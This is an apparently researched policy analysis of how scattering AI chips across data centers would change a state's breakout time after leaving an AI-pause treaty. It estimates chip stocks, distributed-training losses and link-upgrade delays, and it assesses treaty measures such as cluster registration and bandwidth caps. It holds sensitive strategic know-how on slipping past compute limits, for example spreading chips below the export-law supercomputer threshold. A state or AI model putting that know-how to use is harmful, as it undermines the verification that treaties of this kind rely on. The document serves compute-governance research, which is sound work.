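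Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock has grown at the same rate and chips take three months to install, about 37 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of November, 27 million of them in the United States.

Epoch AI's estimate of its database's coverage gives the same world total, about 37 million H100-equivalents. The 99 sites in the database have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. At the five largest sites' ratio of about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would hold about 17 million, or 46% of the world total. The close match is partly luck, since older sites have less efficient chips. The confidence interval for coverage implies a world total between 22 and 57 million.

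The ten largest American sites held about 7 million H100-equivalents in late November. This sum is less reliable than the March one because a few of the smaller sites' figures are older estimates or projections.

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American stock | 14.5 million | 27 million (16–41 million) |
| C1 | 5% | 5% (4–9%) |
| C10 | 22% | 26% (17–45%) |

The remaining three-quarters of the American stock is spread across many smaller sites. Worldwide, Epoch AI's database is missing about 20 million H100-equivalents. If none of the missing sites exceeds 100 megawatts, there are at least 180 of them, and probably several hundred. SemiAnalysis tracks 5,000 data centers of all kinds, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

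The American stock of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the capacity of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

C1 and C10 also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are less than about 10 km apart and have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. SemiAnalysis combines several campuses into one site in its ranking, and using that definition would raise both C1 and C10.

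The five largest sites belong to five companies, and some have several users. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2. A government that wanted to train on the ten largest sites would therefore have to take over or coordinate many companies and evict their customers. But many of the sites are near one another, so short links could connect them. Of the 99 sites in the database, 15 are in Texas, seven in Ohio and seven in Virginia.

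### The largest Chinese sites

China's largest known AI data center has about a twelfth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and belongs to the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* suggests that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use its chips. The table lists five of the largest sites that Epoch AI has described.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Chips |
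|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | Ascend 910C, some 910B |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW | Ascend 910B, 910C and 950PR; Nvidia H20 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 MW | – |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 |

Together, the five hold 337,000 H100-equivalents. If China held 5% to 10% of the world's 37 million in November 2026, it had between 1.9 and 3.7 million. C1 would then be 3% to 7%, about the same as in the United States, unless analysts have missed a larger site.

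C10 is harder to estimate because only five of the ten sites are known. Those five hold at least 9% of the larger estimate of China's stock. If the other five were each as big as Huawei's site in Wuhu, the ten would hold up to 32% of the smaller estimate. C10 is probably between these figures and, again, similar to the American one. China's sites are much smaller than American ones because its whole stock is smaller.

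Four of the five known sites are in the north, within about 300 km of one another. Together they hold 284,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the largest site. The East Data, West Computing program has encouraged this clustering.

A large part of the Chinese stock is scattered much more widely. In 2023, China had 633 large data centers, 60 "intelligent computing centers" built for AI and 14 national supercomputing centers, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Most of the 633 probably serve ordinary cloud customers. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects in western China that average about 3,000 chips each, though the developers planned to concentrate 70% of the capacity. Companies have built dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou in the past few years, including Huawei's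 largest, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A site there would be well over 1,000 km from the northern cluster.

Epoch AI expects the VNET site, China's largest, to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, about three times its present size.

### Chip types, uses and idle capacity

Chinese sites get much less computing from each megawatt than American ones. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 560 at VNET's site and 190 at Alibaba's. Zhangbei has H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing in China, but its chips may perform worse in practice.

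The United States and China would both have to work with several kinds of chips. Among the five largest American sites, New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips and the others mainly use Nvidia's. Google's sites use its own TPUs. In China, the Wuhu site alone has four types. A state could limit a run to sites with the same type of chip, but it would then have fewer chips available.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power, chips and cost, but not the capacity of its internal network, so its database doesn't show which sites could join a training run immediately and which would first need new switches. VNET says its Ulanqab campus handles training for large language models, but for most other sites, outsiders know at best who rents the chips. Epoch AI is unsure even how the large cloud companies divide their chips overall among renting them out, developing their own models and running their other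 products.

Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, cites press reports that some Chinese facilities run at about 20% utilization and that up to 80% of new capacity is unused. In the area around Horinger, about 76% of the rack space is occupied, and Epoch AI multiplies its chip counts for Huawei's campus by this rate. Large AI data centers in the United States typically draw 60% to 80% of their maximum power.

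Idle chips help a government in a breakout if they are installed and powered, because it can use them without taking computing away from anyone. But if "unused capacity" means empty racks, counting it as chips would overstate both how many chips the state has and how widely they are scattered.

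## A worked estimate of the breakout time lost

Suppose a state has 500,000 H100-equivalents that it can power and staff, 100,000 of them at its largest site, and wants to train a model with 1e27 FLOP. China had about four times as many chips at the end of 2025. The run would be about twice the size of Grok 4's, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in October 2025.

An H100 performs at most 9.89e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, all 500,000 chips on one campus with a perfect network would finish the run in 78 days. The largest site, which has 20% of the chips, would take 390 days alone. The state therefore finishes sooner by using all its sites only if the efficiency factor is above 0.2.

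| Efficiency factor | Training time | Added by scattering | Link bandwidth that gives this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 days | – | – |
| 0.95 | 82 days | 4 days | 21 Tbit/s |
| 0.9 | 87 days | 9 days | 10 Tbit/s |
| 0.5 | 156 days | 78 days | 1.1 Tbit/s |
| 0.25 | 312 days | 234 days | 0.4 Tbit/s |

The last column assumes that the sites train a dense trillion-parameter model synchronously, and that the chips stop computing during every exchange. Such a run would use about 170 trillion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest a batch size of about 350 million tokens, so the run would take 480,000 steps of 14 seconds each. If exchanges overlapped perfectly with computing, links of 1.1 Tbit/s would be enough to avoid any loss.

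The bandwidth needed depends heavily on the model. With the proportions in Epoch AI's 23-site design, a 1e27 FLOP run would train a mixture-of-experts model of about 10 trillion parameters, and a factor of 0.95 would require links of roughly 300 Tbit/s. A batch a third as large would triple the bandwidth needed for either model.

### Evidence for each factor

A factor of 0.95 fits the tests over dedicated links. Nvidia's run between Chicago and Ashburn kept 96% of its speed, and China Telecom reported 97% to 99% over 500 km. Epoch AI designed its network for a 5% loss. All these cases involve plenty of bandwidth, and the tests joined only a few sites.

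This estimate can treat nearby buildings as one site. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta network with 1:2.8 oversubscription between buildings, the same as between zones inside a building. At that ratio, if each chip has a 400 Gbit/s port, 50,000 chips can send about 7,000 Tbit/s to other buildings, over 300 times what the trillion-parameter model needs.

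Ordinary switches lack the buffers that long links need, so they drop packets even when the links have enough bandwidth. A state that reused ordinary switches at both ends would probably fall short of 0.95.

Training that synchronizes rarely could reach an efficiency of about 0.9 with a handful of model copies. Charles and colleagues measured a penalty equal to about 6% more computing for four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model. Chips at faster sites also lose time waiting for slower ones. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small test on separate supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. With the same batch size everywhere, all the GPUs except the slowest stood idle for part of each round. Giving the faster hardware larger batches cut idle time to 8%.

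Together, the 6% and the 8% give a factor of about 0.87. In the supercomputer test, the time lost to each exchange stayed nearly constant when the number of steps between exchanges varied 20-fold, so the sites could make this loss small by exchanging less often. Sites in the test also claimed blocks of training data whenever they were ready, and three sites ended up with shares of 5.5 to 3 to 1 that nobody had set in advance. This method would suit a state with unequal facilities.

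The 6% comes from a model a hundredth the size of the one in this example. *Decoupled DiLoCo* found no consistent loss of quality with eight copies, so 0.9 might be pessimistic if that result holds for much larger models.

Training independent copies of the model also loses less time to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 600,000 chips divided among eight copies and finds that they do useful work 94% of the time, compared with 69% for a synchronous run. But a state with one campus could divide its chips the same way, so the gain comes from the training method rather than from scattering the chips.

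A factor of 0.5 fits a state that starts in a hurry with many copies. Epoch AI's estimates of the extra computing needed correspond to factors of 0.56 for 23 copies and 0.36 for 200. Pluralis-8B reached 63% of a conventional cluster's speed over mostly home connections. Badly chosen settings could delay a state as much as the network does.

The factor of 0.25 is a stress case. The closest measurement is NTT's run on six chips over the ordinary internet, which took 4.66 times as long as the same run at one site. A state could lose this much by training synchronously over links that are far too slow, or by combining hundreds of copies with poor settings. Its largest site alone would then do almost as well, and the few sites with good connections would do better still.

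### Waiting for links or starting at once

The times in the table leave out preparation. Diverting switches and transceivers from other uses would probably take one to three months, and so would lighting dark fiber. Crews can do both at the same time, so 60 days is a reasonable central assumption for a state that already has the equipment. A state that must order it could wait more than a year.

If the state waits for fast links and then trains at a factor of 0.95, the run takes 82 days plus the wait. If it starts at once with rare synchronization at a factor of 0.5, the run takes 156 days. Waiting is faster only if the links are ready in less than 74 days.

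The state can also start with rare synchronization and switch when the links are ready. Suppose this happens after W days. The chips have by then done W/2 of the 78 days' work, and they do the rest at a factor of 0.95:

**total time = W + (78 − 0.5 × W) / 0.95 = 82 + 0.47 × W**

Each day of delay to the links adds only about 0.47 days to the run, because a day at a factor of 0.5 does 53% as much work as a day at 0.95. The formula holds for delays of up to 156 days, by which point the run would finish without the links.

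| Plan | Links ready after 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then train synchronously | 112 days | 142 days | 172 days | 262 days |
| Start at once, never upgrade | 156 days | 156 days | 156 days | 156 days |
| Start at once, upgrade later | 96 days | 111 days | 125 days | 156 days |

How much the fast links are worth depends on how well rare synchronization works. At a factor of 0.9, waiting for the links saves time over a run without an upgrade only if they take less than five days, and each day of delay adds about 0.05 days to the upgraded run. The state could reasonably skip the links in that case. At 0.25, waiting saves time for delays of up to 230 days, and each day of delay adds 0.74 days to the upgraded run.

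In theory, starting at once and upgrading the network during the run always finishes sooner than waiting for the upgrade, but changing the training method partway through is somewhat risky. When Acker and colleagues trained a small model with rare synchronization and then fine-tuned it synchronously, its scores didn't recover. Crews would also have to install equipment at sites where the chips are working, and stopping the whole run for ten days to do so would delay its finish by about ten days.

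Adding sites during a run looks easier. In one test in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, doubling the chips for half of the run's computation cut the training time by a quarter, the same saving as if the added chips had been used perfectly.

Some sites may need internal networks before they can train even one copy of the model efficiently. If no site can start training until this work is done, each day it takes adds a full day to breakout time, about twice as much as a day of delay to the links between sites. A state with limited crews and transceivers should therefore usually fix its large sites' internal networks first.

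### Moving the chips

A state could instead put all its chips on one campus, where the efficiency factor would be 1. It would have to move the 400,000 chips that are not already at its largest site, or 50,000 servers if each holds eight. SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts for computing equipment. At that rate, all 500,000 would need about 750 megawatts, and the state can't move its existing power connections with the chips.

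Meta has done something similar on a smaller scale. Meta (2025) says it emptied five production data centers and built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in their place "in a matter of months." The buildings stood side by side. According to Converge Digest, Meta rerouted the buildings' workloads, dug new fiber trenches, quadrupled network capacity and designed robots to move the racks. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, reports that the company moved thousands of racks and had to avoid outages that users would notice.

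A state that moved its AI chips would have to clear space as Meta did, and also dismantle, transport and reinstall working AI servers. A government could cut off some services to speed this up, but it would still need enough power and cooling in one place.

xAI's first Colossus cluster is the best guide to how fast a receiving site could be ready. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says that the company filled a closed appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 122 days. Builders had quoted 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's blog post. The factory initially had 15 megawatts of power, enough for only about 10,000 H100s by SemiAnalysis' estimate, so xAI had to find much more. In the United States, Epoch AI reports, utilities take over 55 months to process requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts or more. A government could waive the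 queue, but it would still have to build the substations and power lines.

If moving the chips took them offline for 122 days, the run would finish after 200 days, 44 days later than with rare synchronization at a factor of 0.5. Moving would be faster than rare synchronization only if the chips were offline for less than 78 days. If the state could instead upgrade its links after 60 days, moving would be faster than upgrading only if it took less than 33 days.

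The state could keep the chips working while crews prepared the new site. Suppose the chips trained at a factor of 0.5 for 92 days, then went offline for 30 days before resuming. The run would finish after 154 days, only two days earlier than if the chips had stayed where they were.

Moving chips makes more sense for small sites. Suppose that 20% of the chips are at sites too poorly connected to join, and the other sites already have fast links. Without those chips, the run takes 103 days. If crews can move them in 60 days to larger sites with spare power, the run takes 94 days.

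### Changing one input at a time

In the central case, a state starts at a factor of 0.5, connects all its sites after 60 days and continues at 0.95. It finishes after 111 days, 33 days later than one perfect cluster. The table changes one input at a time and shows the days added over a perfect cluster doing the same run.

| Input | Favorable value | Central value | Unfavorable value |
|---|---|---|---|
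| Factor before the upgrade | 0.9: 7 days | 0.5: 33 days | 0.25: 48 days |
| Supply of optics | Links after 14 days: 11 days | After 60 days: 33 days | Never: 78 days |
| Share of chips that get fast links | – | 100%: 33 days | 80%: 45 days; half: 78 days |
| Size of the run | 1e26 FLOP: 8 days | 1e27 FLOP: 33 days | 1e28 FLOP: 69 days |
| Share of time spent generating | 80%: 1–16 days | None: 33 days | – |
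| Utilization | 55%: 31 days | 30%: 33 days | 17%: 36 days |

The factor before the upgrade matters most because it determines how much the supply of optics matters. If the links never arrive, scattering adds 9 days at a factor of 0.9 and 78 days at 0.5. Few tests help to choose between these values for a trillion-parameter model.

The state can reduce the number of long-distance optical modules it needs by training a smaller, dense model. Twenty sites in a ring need about 1,100 modules of 800 Gbit/s to train the dense trillion-parameter model at a factor of 0.95. The 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would need about 15,000, equal to four weeks of the world's forecast shipments for 2026. Under an embargo, choosing the dense model could save the state months of searching for modules, though that model might be weaker for the same amount of computing.

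In the table, the state leaves out the sites that don't get fast links after the upgrade. Leaving them out is faster than keeping all the sites at a factor of 0.5 only if more than 53% of the chips get fast links. The ten largest American sites have about a quarter of the country's chips, so connecting only those ten wouldn't be enough. The hypothetical state's chips are also more concentrated than those of either the United States or China. If its largest site held 5% of the chips, as the largest American site does, that site alone would take 1,560 days.

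**Size of the run.** Larger runs lose more days but a smaller share of their time. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes 8 days on a perfect cluster and 16 at a factor of 0.5, so it finishes before any links arrive. A run of 1e28 FLOP takes 780 days on the perfect cluster, and scattering adds 9%. Adding chips shortens the run, as reducing its FLOP does, but it also shortens each step. With 2 million chips, each step would take about 3.5 seconds, and the links would have to be four times as fast to keep the same factor.

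**Reinforcement learning and synthetic data.** The added delay depends as much on when the generating happens as on how much of the run it takes. Suppose that generating data takes half of the run's 78 days and is no slower at separate sites. If the state has to pretrain a new model before it can start reinforcement learning, scattering the chips still adds 30 days, because most of the pretraining happens before the links are ready. If the state can first generate synthetic data with an existing model, scattering adds only 12 days. If generating takes 80% of the time, scattering adds 16 days when pretraining comes first and one day when generating comes first.

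Distant generators lose some time, but better software can recover most of it. *TensorHub* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with learners in one data center and generators in another. With an ordinary transfer method, the generators spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step waiting for new weights. A better method shortened the step to 60 seconds.

**Utilization.** A perfect cluster would take 43 days at 55% utilization and 138 days at 17%, the extremes that Epoch AI has seen in past runs. Scattering the chips across sites adds almost the same number of days in both cases, because the wait for links doesn't change. A state with several generations of chips may fall below 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a South Korean broker's report that Colossus 1, which mixes three types of Nvidia GPUs, ran at 11%, compared with 40%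 or more at Meta and Google. At 11%, even the perfect cluster would need 213 days. Mixing chips causes that loss, which could also occur on a single campus.

The training time also depends on the number format. SemiAnalysis calculates that 100,000 H100s could do about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers, so the largest site alone would finish this run in 167 days instead of 390. The time falls because the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and because the estimate implies about 35% utilization instead of 30%. All 500,000 chips would finish in 33 days on a perfect cluster, but scattering them would still add about 30 days in the central case.

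### Published views on the delay

Epoch AI's 5% figure would add only four days to this run, but it doesn't include the time to build the network. With a 60-day build, the delay is 33 days if the state trains in the meantime and 64 days if it doesn't.

The most pessimistic calculation comes from Corning, which makes optical fiber. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* simulates two data centers with a total of 8,192 GPUs and finds that training a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s takes about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 0.3 km. On older A100s, the slowdown is fourfold. The paper recommends distances of 10 to 100 km and promotes hollow-core fiber. Light travels faster in this fiber, which cuts the H100 slowdown to 17-fold.

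A 26-fold slowdown would turn 78 days into more than five years. Nvidia's real run over the same distance lost only about 4%, with a larger model and fewer GPUs. The simulation exchanges gradients layer by layer, so each step incurs the fiber delay many times. It also assumes that chips compute at their theoretical peak speed, which leaves much less computing time to overlap with the exchanges than a real run has. Larger messages and a hierarchical all-reduce would avoid most of the delay, so the result is more a warning about badly arranged software than an estimate of the slowdown a competent state would face.

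In *Transformer*, Ege Erdil calls training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. For synchronous training, the arithmetic supports his claim. At 10 Gbit/s, sending the gradient of the trillion-parameter model takes 27 minutes, while computing each step takes 14 seconds. If the sites instead exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each exchange takes about seven minutes and the chips compute 78% of the time, not counting any loss of quality. *Transformer* adds that it is hard to say how much efficiency scattered training loses.

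*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training at the far end of the range, on very small nodes. It finds that scattering the chips this widely requires several times as much hardware but does not rule out large runs.

*AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for an AI pause, aims for a breakout time of two to three years. The central delay of 33 days is 3% to 5% of that, and the 78-day delay without any upgrade is 7% to 11%. In Gan's model, cooperation breaks down once the response window falls below about seven months, and 33 days is roughly a sixth of that threshold.

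A state might need several runs to reach dangerous capabilities, but it has to build the links only once. Five consecutive runs of 1e27 FLOP would take 390 days on a perfect cluster and about 440 days at separate sites, with the links ready after 60 days. According to the proposal, each stronger model speeds up work on the next, so a month lost before the first run could delay the later ones by more than a month if the state's researchers rely on the model from that run.

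## Treaty limits on cluster size and bandwidth

An agreement that caps training could also control how quickly a state could start a large run after leaving, by controlling where the state keeps its chips and how well it connects them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency between chips. Only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would make states gather their chips in monitored facilities.

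### Which clusters a state must register

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 1e22. To enforce this, states would have 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
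- They are networked to work on the same job.

Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore form a cluster whether they were in one building or in three cities connected by 100 Gbit/s links.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold by accident. At 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers, the chips would take two years to reach 1e24 FLOP. The bandwidth figure is lower than the speed of the networks that join AI servers but higher than that of almost any internet connection outside a data center. At 25 Gbit/s, sending the gradient of a trillion-parameter model once takes 11 minutes.

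MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a third threshold to the definition of a cluster. A set of chips now also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The paper added this threshold because a developer could have trained one model on many sets of chips, each too small to count as a cluster. The draft treaty already banned this, but inspectors would have struggled to prove that a small set belonged to a larger network.

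The memory limit matters most for chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed and 96 gigabytes of memory, so 106 of them stay below the computing limit but only 13 stay below the memory limit. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many separate sets. Both estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and MIRI announced them before publishing the full report.

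A state that openly leaves the treaty can ignore all of these thresholds, but the register would still help other governments judge how fast it could move. States would have to list the location, type and number of their chips and the connections between them, and update the register at least every 90 days. Public databases such as Epoch AI's don't cover those connections.

### A legal definition based on volume

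American export law already has a rule that depends on where chips are located. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, defines a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (1 petaflop is 1e15 FLOP per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). The controls on supplying Chinese supercomputers began with a rule of 7 October 2022, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

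The volume corresponds to 400 spaces, each four feet by four feet and 6.5 feet high, and it can include the empty floor between racks and the floors above and below. About 3,000 H100s, or roughly one eight-chip server per space, reach the limit in either kind of arithmetic, so almost any AI hall with that many chips qualifies.

Spreading chips across distant sites can put them outside the definition. If a state spread 500,000 H100s evenly over 200 such sites, each would have 2,500, and none would count as a supercomputer, however fast the links between them, because the definition has no test of network speed. A note does, however, describe a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled cores. Under the MIRI draft, the state would have to register all 200 sites, and fast links would make them count as one cluster.

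### Bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap would let a data center serve existing models but not train new ones. Each copy of a served model answers its own requests, so it sends and receives little more than text and has no gradients to exchange.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient is 1.34 terabytes, so if each training step takes ten seconds, each copy of the model has to send and receive roughly 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole group, or about 1/100,000 of the training bandwidth.

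They also built a prototype and found a similar ratio. The prototype had two servers with two Nvidia A100s each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link, and software on each server recorded the traffic between them. Traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte per second when training a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 10 kilobytes per second when serving a model. Generating images came closest to training, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. Generating video used less because it takes more computing for each byte sent.

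Based on these tests, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers. At that speed, one exchange of a trillion-parameter model's gradient would take 23 days. Loading the model's weights would take just as long, so even a site that only serves models would need an exception. They suggest, as one option, that inspectors check the weights on a trusted server before the site loads them. The limit would also have to grow with the size of the server group, because they estimate that 72 GPUs could need 1.4 megabytes per second just to serve DeepSeek-R1.

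The prototype is a long way from a working treaty measure:

- It used four GPUs, and companies often serve a large model on dozens. The language model in the serving test ran on a single server, so it had little reason to send data to the other one.
- The A100s were plug-in cards without Nvidia's fast links between GPUs, which production training clusters typically have.
- The tests left out experiments, which take up much of AI companies' computing, and non-AI uses such as weather simulation.
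- The monitoring was software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the reports.

A bandwidth cap also wouldn't prevent every kind of training. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating text, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test whether a cap would stop it. A cap on bandwidth between groups of chips also doesn't prevent training inside one group. A single NVL72 rack at 30% utilization would reach the draft's 1e24 limit in about seven months. Training methods that synchronize rarely bring training's bandwidth needs closer to those of serving, and further progress could let some large runs fit within a cap.

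### Caps and breakout time

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose caps as a way to check that a state is complying. How much a cap would slow a state that has stopped complying depends on whether the cap relies on software limits or on missing hardware. Engineers could install software limits like the prototype's in a couple of person-weeks, and a state could remove them about as quickly. If the sites had never had fast switches and cables, the state would have to obtain and install them.

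Installing the networks inside the sites could take longer than connecting the sites to each other, though this is an unpublished inference from equipment counts. Full networks for 500,000 chips would need up to 1.5 million transceivers. Under the same guesses about labor as for a 100,000-chip cluster, installing that many would take 1,000 people 75 days, or 5,000 people 15 days. Linking 20 sites with 100 Tbit/s connections takes only about 5,000 long-distance modules. However, the state could get by with slower networks inside its sites, and many servers already come with fast links between their chips.

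To restrict access to networking equipment, a treaty would have to track switches and transceivers as well as chips. This is hard because ordinary data centers also use switches and transceivers. In the closest published idea, Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could cover the networking equipment inside servers.

### Gathering chips or keeping them apart

The case for each arrangement rests on a few premises, not all of which have a published source.

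1. Inspectors can count and watch chips more easily at a few sites. This is the main argument for gathering chips in the MIRI draft, which would also forbid states to use more sites than inspectors can monitor.
2. Other states can stop gathered chips more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. The MIRI draft adds that concentrated chips are easier to attack in a crisis, and that a state that knows this is less likely to break the agreement.
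3. Gathered chips are a ready cluster if the agreement fails. This has no published source in this form. The MIRI draft does acknowledge that breakout might be too fast if chips continue to exist, but it doesn't discuss how their location affects the time.
4. Keeping chips apart adds to breakout time, by about a month in the central estimate. This is also an inference, and none of the policies that Koopmanschap and Barten list would keep chips apart for this purpose.
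5. Scattered chips are harder to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft calls it unclear whether intelligence agencies could find clusters of 1,000.

The MIRI draft and the third premise conflict on breakout. The draft presents gathering chips at a few large sites as a way to limit a state's chances of breaking out, because other states could attack those sites. This works only if they are willing to attack. A state that openly leaves the treaty would keep its own power on, and attacking data centers in the United States or China could start a war. If other governments would use only sanctions and diplomacy, which are slow, an extra month would help them more than having fewer targets.

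Gathering chips as the MIRI draft proposes would shorten breakout by less than the third premise suggests, because large data centers could stay where they are, under their present owners, and mainly clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. In the worked estimate, a state that moved the poorly connected 20% of its chips after leaving the treaty finished its run in 94 days. The run would take 82 days if the treaty had already made the state move them.

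Inspection also looks easier for sites that a state has declared. The MIRI draft notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, and that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 200 AI sites would need 400 inspectors and ten would need 20. AI sites might need more, but several hundred inspectors would cost little compared with the chips. Undeclared sites are the harder problem, and they would be less conspicuous under a treaty that allowed hundreds of small data centers.

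Small sites matter more if a dangerous model already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Keeping chips apart would not slow a state that already had such a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime based on the MIRI draft and argues that controlling these models would require gathering and monitoring even the small clusters that could run them.

Limits on how many chips each entity owns are a poor substitute for limits on where the chips are located. *AI breakout time* proposes capping the number of chips that any one entity may hold, and lowering the cap if someone releases a model above the permitted level. But a government that left the agreement could seize the chips of every company on its territory. The cap would then slow the government only if those companies' sites were far apart or badly connected.

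Destroying chips would delay a state far more than scattering them. The MIRI draft estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled both their chips and the factories that make them. It doesn't recommend this, on the grounds that the world would lose the use of existing AI models and that monitoring should work. It would let the coalition limit how many chips factories make each year, so that no state stockpiles enough for a quick breakout.

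Remote monitoring of chips might let states have both easy inspection and slow breakout. According to the MIRI draft, chips need to be gathered only because current chips lack secure ways to report what they are doing. The draft cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and suggests that adding them to existing chips could take another one to two. Inspectors could then monitor chips at hundreds of sites without moving them, and a state would still have to connect those sites before it could train on all of them together.
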